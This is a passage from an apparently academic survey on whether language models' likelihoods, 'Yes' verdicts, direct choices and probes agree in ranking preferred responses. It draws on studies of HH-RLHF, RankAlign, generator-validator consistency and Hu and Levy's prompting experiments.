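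Kirin describes the signal as faint, but noisy labels explain some of the faintness. If HH-RLHF labels match the true preference 75% of the time, as rater agreement suggests, then the probe's 61.5% agreement with the labels corresponds to about 73% agreement with true preferences, assuming its errors are independent of the labels' errors.

An earlier version of the paper reported much higher figures, 84.5% for a linear probe and 95.2% for a small network that read both replies. Kirin had tested the network with the preferred reply always first. In a repeat of that test, the network scored 94.9%, but it scored 19.2% with the order reversed, and averaging over both orders gave 64.7%. The linear probe was tested on examples from its own training pairs. A second version introduced a different error by cutting off the ends of long conversations, which removed the replies and left 7.7% of held-out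 pairs identical.

Even a carefully tested probe shows only that an outside program can extract the preference from the model's representations, and the model may not use that information when it writes or judges a response. A linear probe can also miss information that a weighted sum cannot extract, as the nonlinear network's higher score suggests. Kirin's experiments cover one model family and one dataset, and they do not include ranking accuracy. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, models ranked HH-RLHF responses at close to chance by average log-likelihood, but this is hard to compare with Kirin's results because the models were different and likelihood scoring, unlike a probe, is not fitted to labelled pairs.

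### Competition between wordings

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, explain why likelihood and a "Yes" verdict can diverge. Their example is a question asking what a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart is called. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, so both can have a "Yes" probability near 1. But their likelihoods can't both be near 1, because the likelihoods of all possible answers sum to 1.

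To make this precise, they describe an idealised agent that is unsure which answers are correct but gives only answers that it considers correct. Let V(y) be the probability that the agent considers y correct, and let s(y) be the average probability that it says y when it does. Then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = V(y)\, s(y)$$

Here are invented values for three answers:

| Answer | V | s | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
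| "Heart attack" | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.882 |
| "Myocardial infarction" | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| "Stroke" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |

"Stroke" is more likely than "myocardial infarction", although the agent is nearly sure that "myocardial infarction" is correct and doubts that "stroke" is.

For a preference pair, taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{V(y_w)}{V(y_l)} + \log \frac{s(y_w)}{s(y_l)}$$

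If V is 0.9 for the preferred response and 0.3 for the dispreferred one, the verdicts contribute 1.1 nats. In the pair about bath toys, the likelihood gap was 423.4 nats in the other direction, so 1.1 nats would hardly matter. Verdicts determine the order only if s is similar for both responses or V is extremely small for one of them. An agent with sensible verdicts could therefore have a ranking accuracy of 50% or lower.

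Real language models do not behave exactly like this agent. They sometimes write an answer and then reject it when asked whether it is correct, an inconsistency that *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) set out to measure. The agent also treats every response as either correct or incorrect, but many preference pairs contain two acceptable replies of different quality.

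The same reasoning suggests a correction. Suppose the researcher also asks for an incorrect answer, and let π' and s' be the corresponding quantities for that request. The agent now says y only when it considers y incorrect, so π'(y|x) = (1 − V(y)) s'(y). Dividing the first equation by this one gives

$$\frac{V(y)}{1 - V(y)} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi'(y \mid x)} \cdot \frac{s'(y)}{s(y)}$$

A common phrase is probable under both requests, so its advantage should largely cancel out. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that the last factor is close to 1, but they cannot check this directly. They also test pointwise mutual information, a correction that requires less computation. It subtracts the response's log-likelihood without the prompt from its log-likelihood with the prompt.

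### Comparisons on the same model and items

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that comparing probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than asking the models for their judgment. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. One task tested whether the models favoured "The archer released the arrow" over "The archer released the interview", and another whether they favoured "Every child has studied" over "Every child have studied". On grammar, asking a model to choose between two sentences worked better than asking whether each sentence was good.

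The scoring rule explains part of the yes-or-no question's weakness. It counted an answer as correct only if "Yes" was more probable than "No" for a good sentence, or less probable for a bad one. A model that always gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No" would score 50%, even if its "Yes" probability was higher for every good sentence than for its bad counterpart. Garg and colleagues' method would give that model 100%.

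The sentences in each of Hu and Levy's pairs are also nearly identical, so their length and wording have little effect on which is more likely. The responses in preference pairs are seldom this similar. Hu and Levy's result is therefore good evidence for using likelihood to test grammar, but weak evidence for using it to compare chat replies.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the two readings on short answers from Gemma 2 2B. "Fruit" was the most probable continuation of a sentence beginning "Olives are a kind of", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. Across many such questions about categories, the correlation between the log-odds of the answer's first token and the log-odds of "Yes" was 0.76. It was 0.55 among correct answers alone, and 0.19 among correct answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Both readings could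 often separate right answers from wrong ones, which raised the overall correlation, but they agreed much less on how to rank the right answers.

The 2026 paper by Rodriguez and colleagues extends the comparison to longer responses. The table shows how often a correct response ranks above an incorrect response to the same prompt, which is a form of ranking accuracy.

| Task | Model | Total log-likelihood | Minus log-likelihood without the prompt | Minus log-likelihood when asked for an incorrect answer |
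|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Gemma 2 9B | 57.5% | 81.0% | 64.5% |
| Programming | Gemma 4 31B | 65.7% | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| Naming members of a category | Gemma 2 9B | 66.9% | 77.7% | 81.2% |

They kept a model for a task only if its "Yes" odds ranked more than 65% of such pairs correctly. On instruction following, Gemma 2 9B's "Yes" odds therefore scored at least 7 points higher than its total log-likelihood. Correcting for frequency then raised the likelihood-based score by 23.5 points without any training, so the model's token probabilities contained much more information about correctness than the total log-likelihood showed.

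Some of that gain probably comes from length, since incorrect responses with high likelihood were often short and generic. The test used only 20 prompts. On programming, the researchers put the variable names of every correct solution in capitals to make them less likely, so the uncorrected score there understates how well likelihood would do on ordinary code.

More accurate likelihood rankings did not always agree more closely with the "Yes" odds. On programming, subtracting the response's log-likelihood without the prompt raised accuracy but lowered the correlation with the "Yes" odds from 0.34 to 0.22.

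### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

If a model ranks pairs well by "Yes" probability or direct choice but not by likelihood, it can distinguish the responses, but its likelihood doesn't reflect the difference. The result for instruction following fits this pattern. The question is still open for ordinary preference data, because no published study appears to have applied all four readings to the same model and the same human preference pairs. Such a study would need only an open-weight model and a dataset like HH-RLHF.

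If only a probe succeeds, the information is present in the model's representations, but there is no evidence that the model uses it. If every reading fails, the model may be unable to tell the responses apart, but it is also possible that the labels are too noisy, the questions are badly phrased, or a small model cannot follow the yes-or-no format. Testing pairs on which many raters agree would help rule out noisy labels. Hu and Levy caution that failure under prompting is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the same holds for low ranking accuracy.

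As models improve, their ability to judge answers may grow faster than their ability to write them. *UQ* (2025) found this pattern on hard questions, but it also found that models that wrote better answers were not always better at judging them. A model's high win rate therefore does not guarantee that its verdicts are reliable.

Two readings can agree and both be wrong, since a model could favour long answers under both. Training can also increase agreement while reducing accuracy. *RankAlign* trained Gemma 2 2B to make its "Yes" probabilities follow the order of its answer likelihoods. On TriviaQA, the correlation between the two among correct answers rose from 0.19 to 0.57. But the share of correct answers for which the model favoured "Yes" fell from 63.7% to 39.8%, and correct answers dropped far down the model's ranking of answers by likelihood.
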